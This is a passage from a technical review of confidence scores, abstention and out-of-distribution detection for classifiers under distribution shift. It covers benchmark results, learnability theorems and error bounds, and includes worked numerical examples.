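Liang and colleagues used two natural shifts, which are a more realistic test than artificial corruptions. The first dataset contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with 178 classes, and the shifted images come from cameras at new locations. The second contains Amazon reviews that a language model sorts into five classes, and the shifted reviews come from new customers.

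| Score | Wildlife, all coverages | Wildlife, up to 10% | Amazon, all coverages | Amazon, up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 10.0 | 1.84 | 14.2 | 1.83 |
| Softmax | 10.1 | 1.38 | 14.0 | 1.88 |
| Energy | 34.4 | 36.1 | 14.4 | 1.98 |

The margin only matches the softmax on both natural shifts, and it is slightly worse at low coverage on the wildlife photographs. Each task has only one classifier, so the result could be due to the network as much as the shift. The margin may not have helped because the logits of these two networks were already on a reasonable scale.

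*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* by Kalita and Singh (2026) fits this explanation. It measured how well several scores separated right from wrong predictions on four smaller datasets with at most ten classes each. The average AUROC was 0.874 for the margin and 0.876 for the softmax, with or without temperature scaling. Neither correcting the scale nor switching to the margin improved the average.

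### Likelihood ratios and combined scores

Heng and Soh's *Know When to Abstain* derives the best possible ranking score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Let p_c(x) be the density at x of the target points that the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) the density of those it gets wrong. For any given share of correct predictions accepted, ranking by the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x) lets through the fewest wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, this gives the same order as ranking by the probability that the prediction is correct. Points from new classes count toward p_w, so they need no separate treatment.

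The softmax ranking is optimal if, for every input, the maximum softmax probability equals the true probability that the prediction is correct. The margin ranking is also optimal if, in addition, all classes below second place have negligible probability. Both conditions must hold on the target distribution, and new-class points such as the aeroplane violate the first.

Heng and Soh avoid relying on the logits by estimating the ratio from the training data. They measure the distance from a new point to its nearest neighbours among the training points the classifier labelled correctly, and the distance to its nearest neighbours among those it mislabelled. The score is the logarithm of the second distance minus the logarithm of the first. A point at distance 2 from the correct examples and 4 from the mistakes scores ln 4 − ln 2, about 0.69, and swapping the distances gives −0.69. The method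 requires labelled training data on which the classifier still makes some mistakes.

The experiments used CLIP, a vision-language model, on ImageNet and six shifted versions of it; EVA on ImageNet and three shifted versions; and a language model on Amazon reviews. The shifted test sets also included the source data. The table gives average areas.

| Score | CLIP | EVA | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
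| Softmax | 8.43 | 5.43 | 13.9 |
| Margin | 5.67 | 4.11 | 14.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 9.83 | 5.56 | 21.3 |
| Ratio of neighbour distances | 5.89 | 4.31 | 14.2 |
| Ratio plus margin | 5.01 | 4.00 | 13.8 |
| SIRC | 14.8 | 5.87 | 14.0 |

Using mistakes as well as correct examples cuts the area of the nearest-neighbour score by 40% on CLIP. The ratio alone is slightly worse than the margin on the images. Adding the two gives a better score than either, although the gain over the margin is small on EVA. On the Amazon reviews, the softmax again does slightly better than the margin. CLIP's margin also does much better than its softmax on unshifted ImageNet images, with an area of 4.83 against 9.08, so the margin's advantage on CLIP does not depend on a shift.

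In 2022, Xia and Bouganis proposed an earlier combined score, SIRC, to reject both new-class points and ordinary errors. It combines the softmax score with a measure of the features, such as their overall size or the ViM residual. Its results have been uneven. Liang and colleagues measured areas of 6.52 for SIRC and 6.56 for the softmax on EVA's full mixture. In Heng and Soh's test on CLIP, SIRC did much worse than the softmax alone.

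### Confident errors that the softmax misses

Shin and Kim studied why combining feature scores with the softmax often fails to improve on the softmax alone. They found that a score can predict errors well by itself and still add almost nothing, because the softmax already contains the same information. Comparing an image's features only with those of training images in the predicted class, instead of all training images, raised the AUROC of a feature score by 5.6 percentage points. Only 0.2 points of this gain remained after they combined the score with the softmax.

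Their detector, CANARY, therefore discards the directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. It measures how far the remaining part of the features lies from that of training images in the predicted class. It then converts both this distance and the softmax score into percentiles, s_r and s_m, among correctly classified validation images, with low percentiles for suspicious inputs. The final score is

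w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r.

Suppose one image has percentiles of 0.9 for the softmax and 0.01 for the features, and another has 0.5 for both. With w = 0.7, their scores are −1.46 and −0.69, so the classifier would reject the first image sooner despite its high confidence. With w = 0.95, the scores are −0.33 and −0.69, and the order reverses. Shin and Kim chose w for each network using source data, and it ranged from 0.70 for a network with a weak softmax score to 0.95 for those with a strong one.

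The experiments covered five networks, each tested on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, for a total of 385 cases. CANARY's excess area was no larger than the softmax's in 382 cases and larger by a tiny amount in the other three. The version of SIRC with the ViM residual matched or beat the softmax in only 289. The average improvement was modest. CANARY reduced the excess area from 8.75 to 7.80 on the weakest network and from 5.82 to 5.78 on a vision transformer. The comparison included 19 other scores but not the margin, so we can't tell how much of the gain would have come from simply switching to the margin.

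CANARY still cannot catch errors on images whose features are entirely typical of the wrong class.

### Checking whether a prediction survives small changes

Another way to look for confident errors is to alter the image slightly and check whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh applied six mild alterations, such as a small rotation, blur and added noise, and combined the results into a consistency score. On unaltered test sets, the score's average AUROC was 0.819, lower than that of either the margin or the softmax, even though it required seven runs of the network per image instead of one.

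The margin explains most of this result, since an alteration must reduce it to zero to change the label. Among images with similar margins, how far the logits moved separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515. The label changes therefore occurred mainly on images that already had low margins.

Noise was an exception. On CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of added noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blurring was the most useful alteration, and by itself it reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes part of the noise, so a predicted label that changes afterward probably depended on the noise. On already blurry images, the consistency score did worse than the margin.

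The benefit did not carry over to unfamiliar shifts. When Kalita and Singh fitted a combination of confidence and consistency on labelled examples of the same noise, it improved AUROC by 0.13 over confidence alone. When they fitted it on the other families of corruption and tested it on noise, the improvement was 0.002. With blur as the unfamiliar family, the combination's AUROC was 0.046 lower than that of confidence alone. Someone with labelled examples of the shift could also use them to retrain the classifier.

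A change in class proportions can also produce confident errors. In the retinal scans Kalita and Singh used, 47% of training images were normal and 8% showed drusen (small deposits under the retina), but the test set had equal numbers of all four classes. One network recognized only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong predictions on them were as stable under small alterations as its other predictions.

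If only the class proportions have changed, a direct correction is to add to each logit the logarithm of the ratio of the class's share in the target to its share in training. For these scans, this raises the drusen logit by ln(0.472/0.080), about 1.77, relative to the normal logit. If a scan's normal logit exceeded its drusen logit by less than this, the drusen logit is now the higher of the two. Across all the networks, the correction raised the share of drusen cases recognized from 14% to 53%. It requires the target's class proportions, and it does not help if the images themselves have changed.

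### Medical images

Distribution shift is common in medical imaging because hospitals use different scanners and treat different patients. In 2026, Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues ran a large benchmark comparing confidence scores for medical image classifiers under such shifts. According to Kalita and Singh, its main finding was that no single score was best in every setting.

The best outlier detector can be a poor choice for rejecting wrong predictions, as Liang and colleagues found with ViM. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) reports another example, from fetal ultrasound. Networks trained to recognize which scanner produced an image were consistently better at detecting outliers. But the main task was to identify the anatomical plane in the image, and networks trained on that task were better at deciding when to abstain. This is plausible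 because identifying the scanner can help show that an image comes from elsewhere, but not whether its anatomy is hard to recognize.

*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) examines medical systems that return only a verdict. Users can't apply a margin threshold to these systems unless the provider also exposes the probabilities. The paper mentions another study that had access to probabilities. That study moved a medical model from one collection of chest X-rays to another and found that simple uncertainty scores from a single model outperformed an ensemble.

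### A language model's answer margins

A model that answers multiple-choice questions gives each answer letter a probability, and the gap between the top two probabilities can serve as a margin. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested this margin with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model since replaced by newer versions. The model answered 300 five-choice questions about videos, first from up to 18 frames and then from six.

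| Frames | Accuracy | Average top probability | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18, whole video | 82.4% | 0.871 | 0.763 |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 0.876 | 0.771 |
| 6, first half only | 77.3% | 0.861 | 0.744 |
| 6, second half only | 78.7% | 0.872 | 0.772 |

Removing two thirds of the frames left the margin almost unchanged, but accuracy also fell by only about one percentage point, or roughly three questions. If six frames are nearly always enough, confidence should hardly move, so this result is weak evidence for Ortiz's conclusion that the model cannot detect when its evidence is insufficient. The conditions that used half the video are better evidence, because with only the second half, accuracy fell by 3.7 points while the margin rose slightly.

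The measure may also hide changes, because it is a gap between probabilities instead of logits. If only two answers are plausible and the logit margin falls from 6 to 4, the probability gap falls only from 0.995 to 0.964. The median top probability was about 0.97, so many of the answers were in this compressed range.

Ortiz also asked the model to state its confidence and accepted answers above a fixed threshold of 0.71. With fewer frames, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, and the error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 9%. This is the desired behavior under shift, but it comes from one test with 161 accepted answers with fewer frames, so the true error rate could easily be several points higher or lower.

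### Why a good ranking does not fix the error rate

A small area under the risk-coverage curve means that good thresholds exist for the tested mixture. EVA's selective risk averaged 0.34% at coverages up to 10%, so at least one margin threshold in that range gave an error rate no higher than this. Finding such a threshold requires labeled data from the target distribution, which someone deploying a classifier usually lacks. Liang and colleagues measured the curves on the test data and left the choice of a threshold to future work, so their experiments neither set nor certified an error rate.

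A threshold chosen on source data can fail even if the shift doesn't change how the margin ranks predictions. If a shift doubled every logit, the ranking and the risk-coverage curve would stay the same. But a threshold of 2 would accept every prediction whose margin used to be above 1, which can change the error rate among accepted predictions.

The error rate among accepted predictions, or selective risk, also depends on the classifier's error rate before abstention. If a threshold accepts 90% of correct predictions and 20% of wrong ones, a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time has a selective risk of 0.02/(0.81 + 0.02), or 2.4%. If a shift raises its error rate to 50% and the threshold still accepts the same shares, the selective risk is 0.10/(0.45 + 0.10), or 18%. The AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions could be the same in both cases.

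*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar result for a network that outlines objects pixel by pixel. Under strong noise and blur, the overlap between its outlines and the correct ones fell from 0.764 to 0.186, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The AUROC for finding wrong pixels fell much less, from 0.765 to 0.655. Rejecting uncertain pixels no longer helped much, because most of the pixels were wrong.

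A classifier can rank patients better in the group where a fixed threshold does worst. *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) divided chest X-rays into four groups by how much a classifier's output changed under small alterations of the image. In the least stable group, the share of disease cases it caught was 25 to 30 percentage points lower than in the more stable groups, although its average confidence was the highest. The AUROC for telling diseased from healthy patients was also highest in this group, so the classifier ranked these patients well but the common threshold was in the wrong place for them.

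Source data may not even be enough to choose a method. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared 12 ways of estimating the uncertainty of numerical predictions on seven engineering datasets. Improvements on source validation data predicted improvements under mild shift, but their rank correlation with improvements under severe shift was 0.04.

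## Theorems on detecting outliers from source data alone

The experiments measured how well scores separate source data from outliers that researchers had already collected. A guarantee also has to cover outliers that nobody has collected, and an engineer setting up a detector may have only source data. Learning theorists have therefore studied what any algorithm can guarantee from source data alone, whatever score it uses, and have found that it can guarantee very little without assumptions about the outliers.

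### A definition of learnability

Suppose an algorithm receives n labelled source points and returns a rule, which either flags an input or accepts it and gives it a class. Let R_in be the rule's error rate on source points and R_out the share of outliers it accepts. If outliers make up a share π of the target, the overall error rate, or risk, is

(1 − π)R_in + πR_out.

In this theory an "outlier" is any point drawn from the outlier distribution, even one that looks like a source point.

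*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers families of pairs, each pair consisting of a source distribution and an outlier distribution. The algorithm chooses its rule from some class, such as all neural networks of a certain size. Outlier detection is learnable for a family if there is one algorithm whose average risk, for every pair, is within ε(n) of the lowest risk in the class, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The algorithm may use knowledge of the family, but it has no data about π, so the bound must hold for every value of π.

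### Overlapping distributions

Let source points follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers N(2,1), in equal numbers. The best possible rule flags everything above 1, where the two densities cross. It wrongly flags 15.9% of source points and accepts 15.9% of outliers, so its risk is 15.9%, which more data cannot reduce.

This alone does not rule out learning, because the definition only requires an algorithm to approach the best risk. Learning is difficult because the best threshold, 1 + ½ ln((1 − π)/π), depends on the outlier share π.

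| Outlier share π | Best threshold | Lowest risk | Risk with the threshold at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.10 | 7.0% | 15.9% |
| 50% | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 90% | −0.10 | 7.0% | 15.9% |

An algorithm with only source data returns the same rule whatever π is, so its risk is a straight line in π, from R_in at π = 0 to R_out at π = 1. The lowest possible risk is zero at both ends, because a rule can accept everything when there are no outliers and flag everything when there are only outliers. If the algorithm's risk were close to zero at both ends, it would also be close to zero in the middle, but no rule has a risk below 15.9% there. So the algorithm's risk must be well above the lowest possible risk for some value of π, however large n is.

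Fang and colleagues generalize this argument. Learning requires the lowest risk to be linear in π, and this condition fails under overlap whenever the class contains rules that make almost no errors on source points and others that make almost none on outliers. They conclude that outlier detection is not learnable over the family of all pairs unless every rule in the class flags the same inputs.

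AUROC does not depend on π, but it has a similar problem because different outliers call for different rankings. For N(0,1) and N(2,1), the best ranking treats points further to the right as more outlying and has the AUROC of 0.92 mentioned earlier. If the outliers follow N(−2,1) instead, the same ranking has an AUROC of only 0.08. The source data are identical in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell which side the outliers are on. No ranking can average more than 0.86 over the two cases, because that average equals its AUROC against an equal mixture of both kinds of outlier, and the best ranking for the mixture, by distance from 0, achieves 0.86. This is a formal counterpart to Li and colleagues' finding that the most useful features depend on the outliers. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of the theory, proves that no algorithm can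 learn under AUROC over all pairs either, provided that its class contains two rankings that order some pair of inputs oppositely.

### Disjoint distributions and limited classes of rules

One might hope to avoid these results by assuming that no input can come from both distributions, since a photograph of an aeroplane is not a photograph of a cat. This means the two distributions have disjoint supports, where a distribution's support is roughly the set of inputs it can produce.

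Fang and colleagues prove that this is not enough for many classes of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. Their theorem also assumes that, for every input, some rule in the class flags it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. A finite VC dimension makes learning possible in ordinary classification, but in outlier detection it can mean that the class is too limited for the variety of possible pairs.

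For example, take the rules that accept one interval of the line and flag everything else. Their VC dimension is 2, because an interval can't accept the outer two of three points without the middle one. Suppose the source produces 1 and 3 equally often and every outlier equals 2. Accepting the interval from 1 to 3 makes no errors on the source, and accepting nothing makes none on the outliers. But when π is one half, the lowest risk an interval can achieve is 25%, by accepting 1 and flagging the rest. The lowest risk is again nonlinear in π, although the supports are disjoint.

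### Fang and colleagues' positive results

Learning is possible over all disjoint pairs if the number of possible inputs is finite and the class is rich enough. One simple algorithm accepts exactly the inputs that appear in the training data. It never accepts an outlier, and with N possible inputs and n training points, it flags on average at most a fraction N/(en) of source points, where e is about 2.718. With 1,000 possible inputs and 100,000 training points, that average is at most 0.37%.

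Fang and colleagues show that, for fully connected ReLU networks, a finite number of possible inputs is both necessary and sufficient for some network size to permit learning over all disjoint pairs. If the number is finite, larger networks also work.

Digital images form a finite set, but this helps little. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels per channel has about 10^7398 possible versions, and memorizing a training set covers almost none of them. Real networks are also far too small to avoid failure. Under AUROC, learning fails over all disjoint pairs once there are at least (28d + 14) log(14d + 7) possible inputs, where d is the VC dimension of the comparisons that the rankings can make. The theorem assumes that the class can rank any chosen input last, which wide enough networks can. Even if d were a trillion, the theorem would apply with about 10^15 possible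 inputs.

Another positive result instead limits the family to finitely many source distributions. If the inputs are also bounded, detection is learnable under risk exactly when, for each source and any tolerance, a single rule comes within that tolerance of the lowest error on the source and of the lowest error on every outlier distribution paired with it. With enough data, the algorithm can identify the source and then use the rule for that source.

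Fang and colleagues consider this case realistic because researchers have only finitely many datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But with a single known source, the algorithm could have the right rule built in and need no data at all. The hard part is finding a rule that accepts cats and dogs and flags everything else that might turn up, and the theorem leaves that to its condition.

The third result restricts the densities. It assumes a known finite measure on the input space and requires an equal mixture of source points and outliers to have a density between 1/b and b everywhere with respect to that measure. For each pair, the class must contain a rule with zero risk, and the class must have a finite multiclass VC dimension. Detection is then learnable, and the excess risk falls at a rate arbitrarily close to 1/√n.

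Suppose an algorithm picks the rule that accepts the smallest volume while flagging at most a share ε of source points. The source has a density of at least 2/b throughout its region, so the rule wrongly rejects a volume of at most bε/2 there. It accepts no more volume than the perfect rule, so it wrongly accepts a volume of at most bε/2 elsewhere. Outliers have a density of at most 2b, so the rule accepts at most a share b²ε of them. With b = 2 and ε = 1%, the bound is 4%.

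The assumption is strong, however. It prevents outliers from concentrating in a small region, but it also requires them to have a density of at least 2/b everywhere the source leaves empty. For example, if the source consists of images of cats and dogs, images of aeroplanes violate the assumption because they do not fill the rest of the image space.

### Accepting only what no outlier could be

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allow any detection rule and ask which assumptions about the distributions make detection learnable. They distinguish two kinds of learnability. Under uniform learnability, for any tolerated excess risk and probability of failure, a number of samples can be fixed in advance that is enough for every pair of distributions in the family. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm determines when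 to stop sampling. It must eventually stop, but the number of samples may depend on the source distribution and may have no upper limit across the family.

Their analysis assumes that the source and outlier distributions in each pair have disjoint supports, so a perfect rule exists for each pair. The outlier share π then no longer matters, because a low enough risk at one value of π makes both errors as small as needed for every other value. For example, if π is 10% and the algorithm has a risk of 0.1%, it accepts at most 1% of outliers and flags at most about 0.11% of source points.

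The central algorithm considers every pair in the family whose source could have produced the sample. It flags any input in the support of at least one of those pairs' outlier distributions, and accepts the rest. For example, suppose the source covers an unknown interval and outliers can be anywhere outside it. Given the samples 2, 5 and 7, the algorithm accepts everything from 2 to 7 but flags 7.1, because the source might end at 7.

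As long as the assumptions hold, this rule never accepts an outlier, so all its errors are false alarms on source points. Learning succeeds if these become rare as the sample grows. The table gives the results, and its last two rows apply in two or more dimensions.

| Assumptions | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Gap of more than τ between the supports | Yes | Yes, if the source support has bounded diameter |
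| Disjoint supports, and a smooth density for the source or for the outliers | Yes | Yes, if the source support has bounded diameter |
| Disjoint supports, convex source support | No | No |
| Disjoint supports, convex source support, and a source with a density | Yes | No, even if the source support has bounded diameter |

### Why disjoint supports alone fail

The proof for the first row uses a source that is uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the algorithm almost certainly stops within M samples. The true source might instead have a hole of width ε, with every outlier at a single point y inside the hole. Samples from the uniform source all miss the hole with probability at least 1 − Mε, so if the hole is small enough, the algorithm behaves almost exactly the same on both sources.

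Let λ be the algorithm's worst average risk over the family, and let p be the probability that it accepts y. If all outliers are at y, the risk is at least πp, so p can be at most about λ/π. The same is true of every point between 0 and 1. On the source without a hole, the algorithm therefore accepts on average at most a share λ/π of the points and wrongly flags the others, which gives a risk of at least (1 − π)(1 − λ/π). Since λ is at least this large, it follows that

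λ ≥ π(1 − π).

With 10% outliers, the worst-case risk is at least 9%. Accepting everything has a risk of 10%, so in the worst case the data hardly help. Drawing more samples doesn't help either, because they would miss a smaller hole.

This example also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if the class has a finite VC dimension and, for each pair, contains a rule that is nearly the best on both the source and the outliers. The example needs only a class of rules that each accept everything between 0 and 1 except one point, and this class has a VC dimension of 1.

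The example is contrived, since real outliers seldom all fall on one point in a tiny hole. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have convenient properties, or because benchmarks test typical cases instead of the worst ones. Proving a guarantee requires stating such properties as assumptions.

### Gaps, smooth densities and convex supports

If every outlier lies more than τ from the source support, an algorithm can safely accept everything within τ of a training point. To bound the false alarm rate, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the region around the source into small cubes with diagonal τ, so the algorithm accepts all of any cube that contains a training point. A source of diameter R in k dimensions needs at most M = (2√k R/τ)^k cubes, and about (M/ε) ln(M/δ) samples keep the false alarm rate to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

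With R = 10τ and ε = δ = 5%, the formula gives about 155,000 samples in two dimensions and about 10²¹ in ten. These are worst-case upper limits on the number of samples needed, and data that occupy a small part of the space need far fewer. Still, the formula gives no useful guarantee for images or for the features of a large network.

Without a limit on the diameter, no fixed sample size is enough, because the source might consist of so many separate clusters that the sample misses most of them. A non-uniform algorithm can first estimate how far the source extends. It draws 148 samples and takes the ball centered on the first that just reaches the farthest. With probability at least 97.5%, this ball contains at least 97.5% of the source. The algorithm then calculates how many more samples it needs inside the ball.

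A smoothness assumption can replace the gap assumption. Garov and Chaudhuri use Hölder continuity, which means that a density changes by at most C·r^γ over a distance r, for known constants C and γ. If the outlier density is smooth and the supports are disjoint, the outlier density is zero at every source point and low nearby. For example, on a line with C = γ = 1, at most 1% of outliers lie within 0.1 of any given source point. If the source density is smooth instead, the algorithm can estimate that density and accept the regions where it is high.

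They note that most standard distributions, including the Gaussian, are smooth in this sense. But a Gaussian source can produce points anywhere, so its support can't be disjoint from that of any outlier distribution. The results apply only to densities that fall continuously to zero at an edge and stay zero beyond it.

A convex support contains every point between any two of its points, so an algorithm can accept any point in the convex hull of the sample, the smallest convex region that contains the sample. This works well on a line, where an average of 1% of a continuous source distribution lies outside the hull of 199 samples.

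The rule can fail almost completely in two dimensions. If the source puts 99% of its probability on the edge of a disc, the hull of any finite sample is a polygon that covers almost none of the edge, so the rule flags about 99% of source points. Requiring the source to have a density excludes this case, because the edge of a convex region has no area and therefore no probability. But the source can still put 99% of its probability in a very thin ring just inside the edge. The thinner the ring, the more samples the algorithm needs, so uniform learning fails.

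### Learning from positive examples

An older branch of learning theory studies the same problem under different names. A learner receives only positive examples, which correspond to source points, but must make few errors on both positives and negatives. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025), Natarajan was the first to study this problem, in 1987, and the early results were mostly discouraging.

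*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) states that a learner that may return any rule can learn from positives alone if and only if the collection containing every region the positives might fill and every intersection of these regions has finite VC dimension. Intervals meet this condition because the intersection of two intervals is again an interval. Half-planes have VC dimension 3 but do not meet it, because their intersections include all convex polygons, and a convex polygon can contain any chosen subset of points on a circle while leaving out the rest. Source data alone are therefore not enough to learn a good rule, even if a straight line separates the source from the outliers.

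The criterion also explains the counterexample to the conjecture. If each region leaves out one point, their intersections can leave out any finite set of points, so the VC dimension rises from 1 to infinity.

More recent work gives the learner information beyond source data. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) describes a "smoothed" version in which the learner has a reference distribution over inputs, tied to the true one by a smoothness condition. The reference distribution resembles the known measure of volume in Fang and colleagues' density result. Methods that use unlabelled target points, covered in a later section, also go beyond source data.

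### From some rule to a margin threshold

A positive theorem shows that some rule works, but that rule may not be a margin threshold. When there is a gap between the supports, the proof uses distances to training points. Fang and colleagues note that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds in this setting if the input space is closed and bounded and the source classes are learnable. In the earlier example with cats around (3, 0) and dogs around (−3, 0), this detector would flag the outlier at (3, 100), even though its margin is the same as a typical cat's.

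Some of Fang and colleagues' theorems cover detectors that threshold the maximum softmax probability, with or without a temperature, or the energy score. The theorem on finite inputs applies to these detectors under both risk and AUROC. The density result also applies to them, but its version for risk treats the whole source as a single class. In that version, learning is possible exactly when a rule with zero risk exists for every pair. With a single source class, any overlap between source and outliers makes learning under risk impossible for these detectors.

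The risk version of the theorem on finite inputs also assumes that flagging a source point incurs at least as much loss as misclassifying it. This suits a pure outlier test but not a classifier that abstains to avoid mistakes, because a rejection then incurs less loss than an error.

These theorems also describe a different procedure from the usual one. They fix the threshold and let the algorithm choose any network of the given size to make the score separate source points from outliers. In practice, engineers first train the network to tell cats from dogs, then choose a threshold. The theorems therefore show that the formula for the score can express a good rule, but they give little evidence about whether ordinary training produces one.

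These theorems do not cover the confidence margin, but the finite-input result extends to it. A large enough network can give its first logit any non-negative value on each of finitely many inputs and set the others to zero. Its margin then equals the first logit, so a margin threshold can accept any subset of the inputs and flag the rest, though the network need not be useful as a classifier.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Semantic or Covariate?* how ordinary training can make the scores useless. They model each class as a Gaussian and the classifier as linear. If the classes are balanced and one other assumption holds, training gives no weight to directions in which the class averages do not differ. This goes further than the null-space argument because it identifies which changes the classifier ignores. For instance, a classifier trained to tell dogs from other objects may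 ignore the features that distinguish breeds, and so fail to flag an unfamiliar breed.

They tested this with four classes in four dimensions, centred on (±σ, ±σ, σ, σ). When outliers differed from one of the classes only in the last two coordinates, the softmax score, the energy score and a gradient-based score all had AUROCs between 0.506 and 0.518. The AUROCs rose to between 0.73 and 0.80 when the outliers also differed in the first coordinate. If σ is 5, outliers centred on (5, 5, −5, −5) lie about 14 standard deviations from the nearest class centre, so a distance threshold would find nearly all of them, but the margin would do no better than guessing because it depends only on the logits. Long and colleagues conclude that no method applied after training can detect such outliers, but their proof covers only methods that use the classifier's outputs.

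A guarantee for the margin itself needs an assumption about margins. Suppose every source point has a margin above some value m₀ and every outlier has a margin below it. An engineer who doesn't know m₀ can set the threshold at the smallest margin among n source samples. The detector then accepts no outliers, and it flags on average at most 1/(n + 1) of source points, or 0.1% with 999 samples. The assumption about outliers can't be checked with source data alone, and the overlap between scores in the benchmark experiments makes it implausible. When source and outlier margins overlap, the best threshold depends on the outlier share, as it does for N(0,1) and N(2,1). This is true even if no image could come from both distributions.

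## Theorems and tests on bounding error over the whole target

An engineer who has deployed a classifier usually has both source data and the unlabeled target inputs that the classifier receives. If the classifier must classify every input, the engineer may want an upper bound on its error over all the target inputs.

### Shifts that move points a short distance

The margin directly bounds the target error when the shift is small. Assume that every target point is a source point that has moved at most r and kept its true class. If the classifier is right about a source point that lies more than r from the decision boundary, the point cannot cross the boundary, so the prediction stays right. The target error is therefore at most the share of source points that are misclassified or within r of the boundary.

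Suppose that 96% of all source points are classified correctly and lie more than 0.5 from the boundary. If the shift moves each point by at most 0.5, the target error is at most 4%. The 96% has to be estimated from labelled source data kept out of training, which adds sampling error. With 10,000 such points, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value) raises the bound to 5.5%, with at most a 1% chance that the bound fails.

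A few points may move more than 0.5. If the average move is 0.01, at most 2% of points can do so, and the 4% bound becomes 6%. New-class points, such as aeroplanes, need separate treatment because they are not source points that have moved. If they make up 5% of the target and the other points move by at most 0.5, the error is at most 5% + 0.95 × 4%, or 8.8%, but the engineer would have to know the new-class share.

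The distance to the boundary is hard to compute for a neural network, but a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast logit differences can change, can be used instead. The stability certificates for single predictions rely on the same constant. Using L, one can bound the target error by the share of source points that are misclassified or have a margin of at most Lr. With L = 10 and r = 0.5, only correct predictions with margins above 5 count as safe.

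The constant L is often far too large. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the simplest calculation gives L = √2 × 2¹⁰, or about 1,450. Safe predictions then need margins above 724. If the layers never stretch distances, L is at most √2 and a margin of 0.71 is enough, but this restriction makes wide margins harder to achieve.

Even a good constant covers only slight changes to an image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so changing each by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.55, and fog moves it much further.

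### Gradual shifts

When a large shift consists of many small ones, unlabelled data from the intermediate stages can help. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) proved the first non-vacuous bound on the error of self-training under gradual shifts in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. In gradual self-training, a classifier labels a batch of slightly shifted inputs, and a new classifier trained on those labels then labels the next batch. This repeats until the batches reach the target distribution.

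Suppose cats fill a disc of radius 2 around (3, 0), dogs fill one around (−3, 0), and the boundary is the vertical axis. Both discs rotate around the origin until they have swapped places after half a turn. The original classifier is now wrong about every point. But if a batch arrives after every 10 degrees of rotation, the centre of each disc moves only about 0.5 between batches, and neither disc reaches the current boundary. The current classifier therefore labels the whole batch correctly, and a new classifier trained on those labels can place its boundary midway between the discs. After 18 batches, the latest classifier still labels every point correctly.

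Kumar and colleagues' analysis indicates that regularization and label sharpening are essential even with unlimited data. Sharpening turns the classifier's probabilities into definite labels. Without sharpening, the classifier would be retrained on its own probabilities, which it already reproduces exactly, so retraining would change nothing. Regularization usually penalizes large weights, which favours boundaries far from the data. Without regularization, the old boundary may already fit the new labels perfectly, so training may not move it back to the middle of the gap.

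Errors can accumulate because each classifier is trained on its predecessor's mistakes. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) reports that the original bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, and proves one that grows only linearly. For example, a bound of 1% that doubled at each step would exceed 100% after seven steps, whereas adding one percentage point per step would give 8%. The newer bound also has a sampling term that shrinks as 1/√(nT) for T batches of n points, so every batch helps tighten the bound.

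### Why unlabelled target data are not enough

After half a turn, the two discs together cover the same region as at the start. An engineer who had only the first and last batches would find no change in the inputs, although every label had changed.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that knowing the labelled source distribution and the distribution of target inputs perfectly is not enough to determine the target error of every classifier. Assumptions about the shift must also leave only one possible probability for each label given each target input.

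The proof compares two labellings of the target that both fit everything known but differ on some inputs. If a classifier predicts, on each of these inputs, the label that is less probable under the first labelling than under the second, its error is higher under the first. The source data and the target inputs are the same in both cases, so no method can determine which error is the true one.

Suppose 20% of target images show an animal in thicker fog than any source image, and the classifier calls all of these animals dogs. They might all be cats, which would add 20 percentage points to its error, or all be dogs, which would add nothing. An upper bound on error that holds in both cases must be at least 20%.

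Restricting the shift helps only if one knows which restriction applies. Covariate shift keeps the probability of each label given the input fixed. Label shift changes the class proportions but keeps the distribution of inputs within each class fixed. Suppose half the source photographs show cats, all indoors, and the other half show dogs, split evenly between indoors and outdoors. A classifier that labels indoor photographs "cat" and outdoor ones "dog" has an error of 25% on the source. The share of indoor photographs then falls from 75% in the source to 60% in the target.

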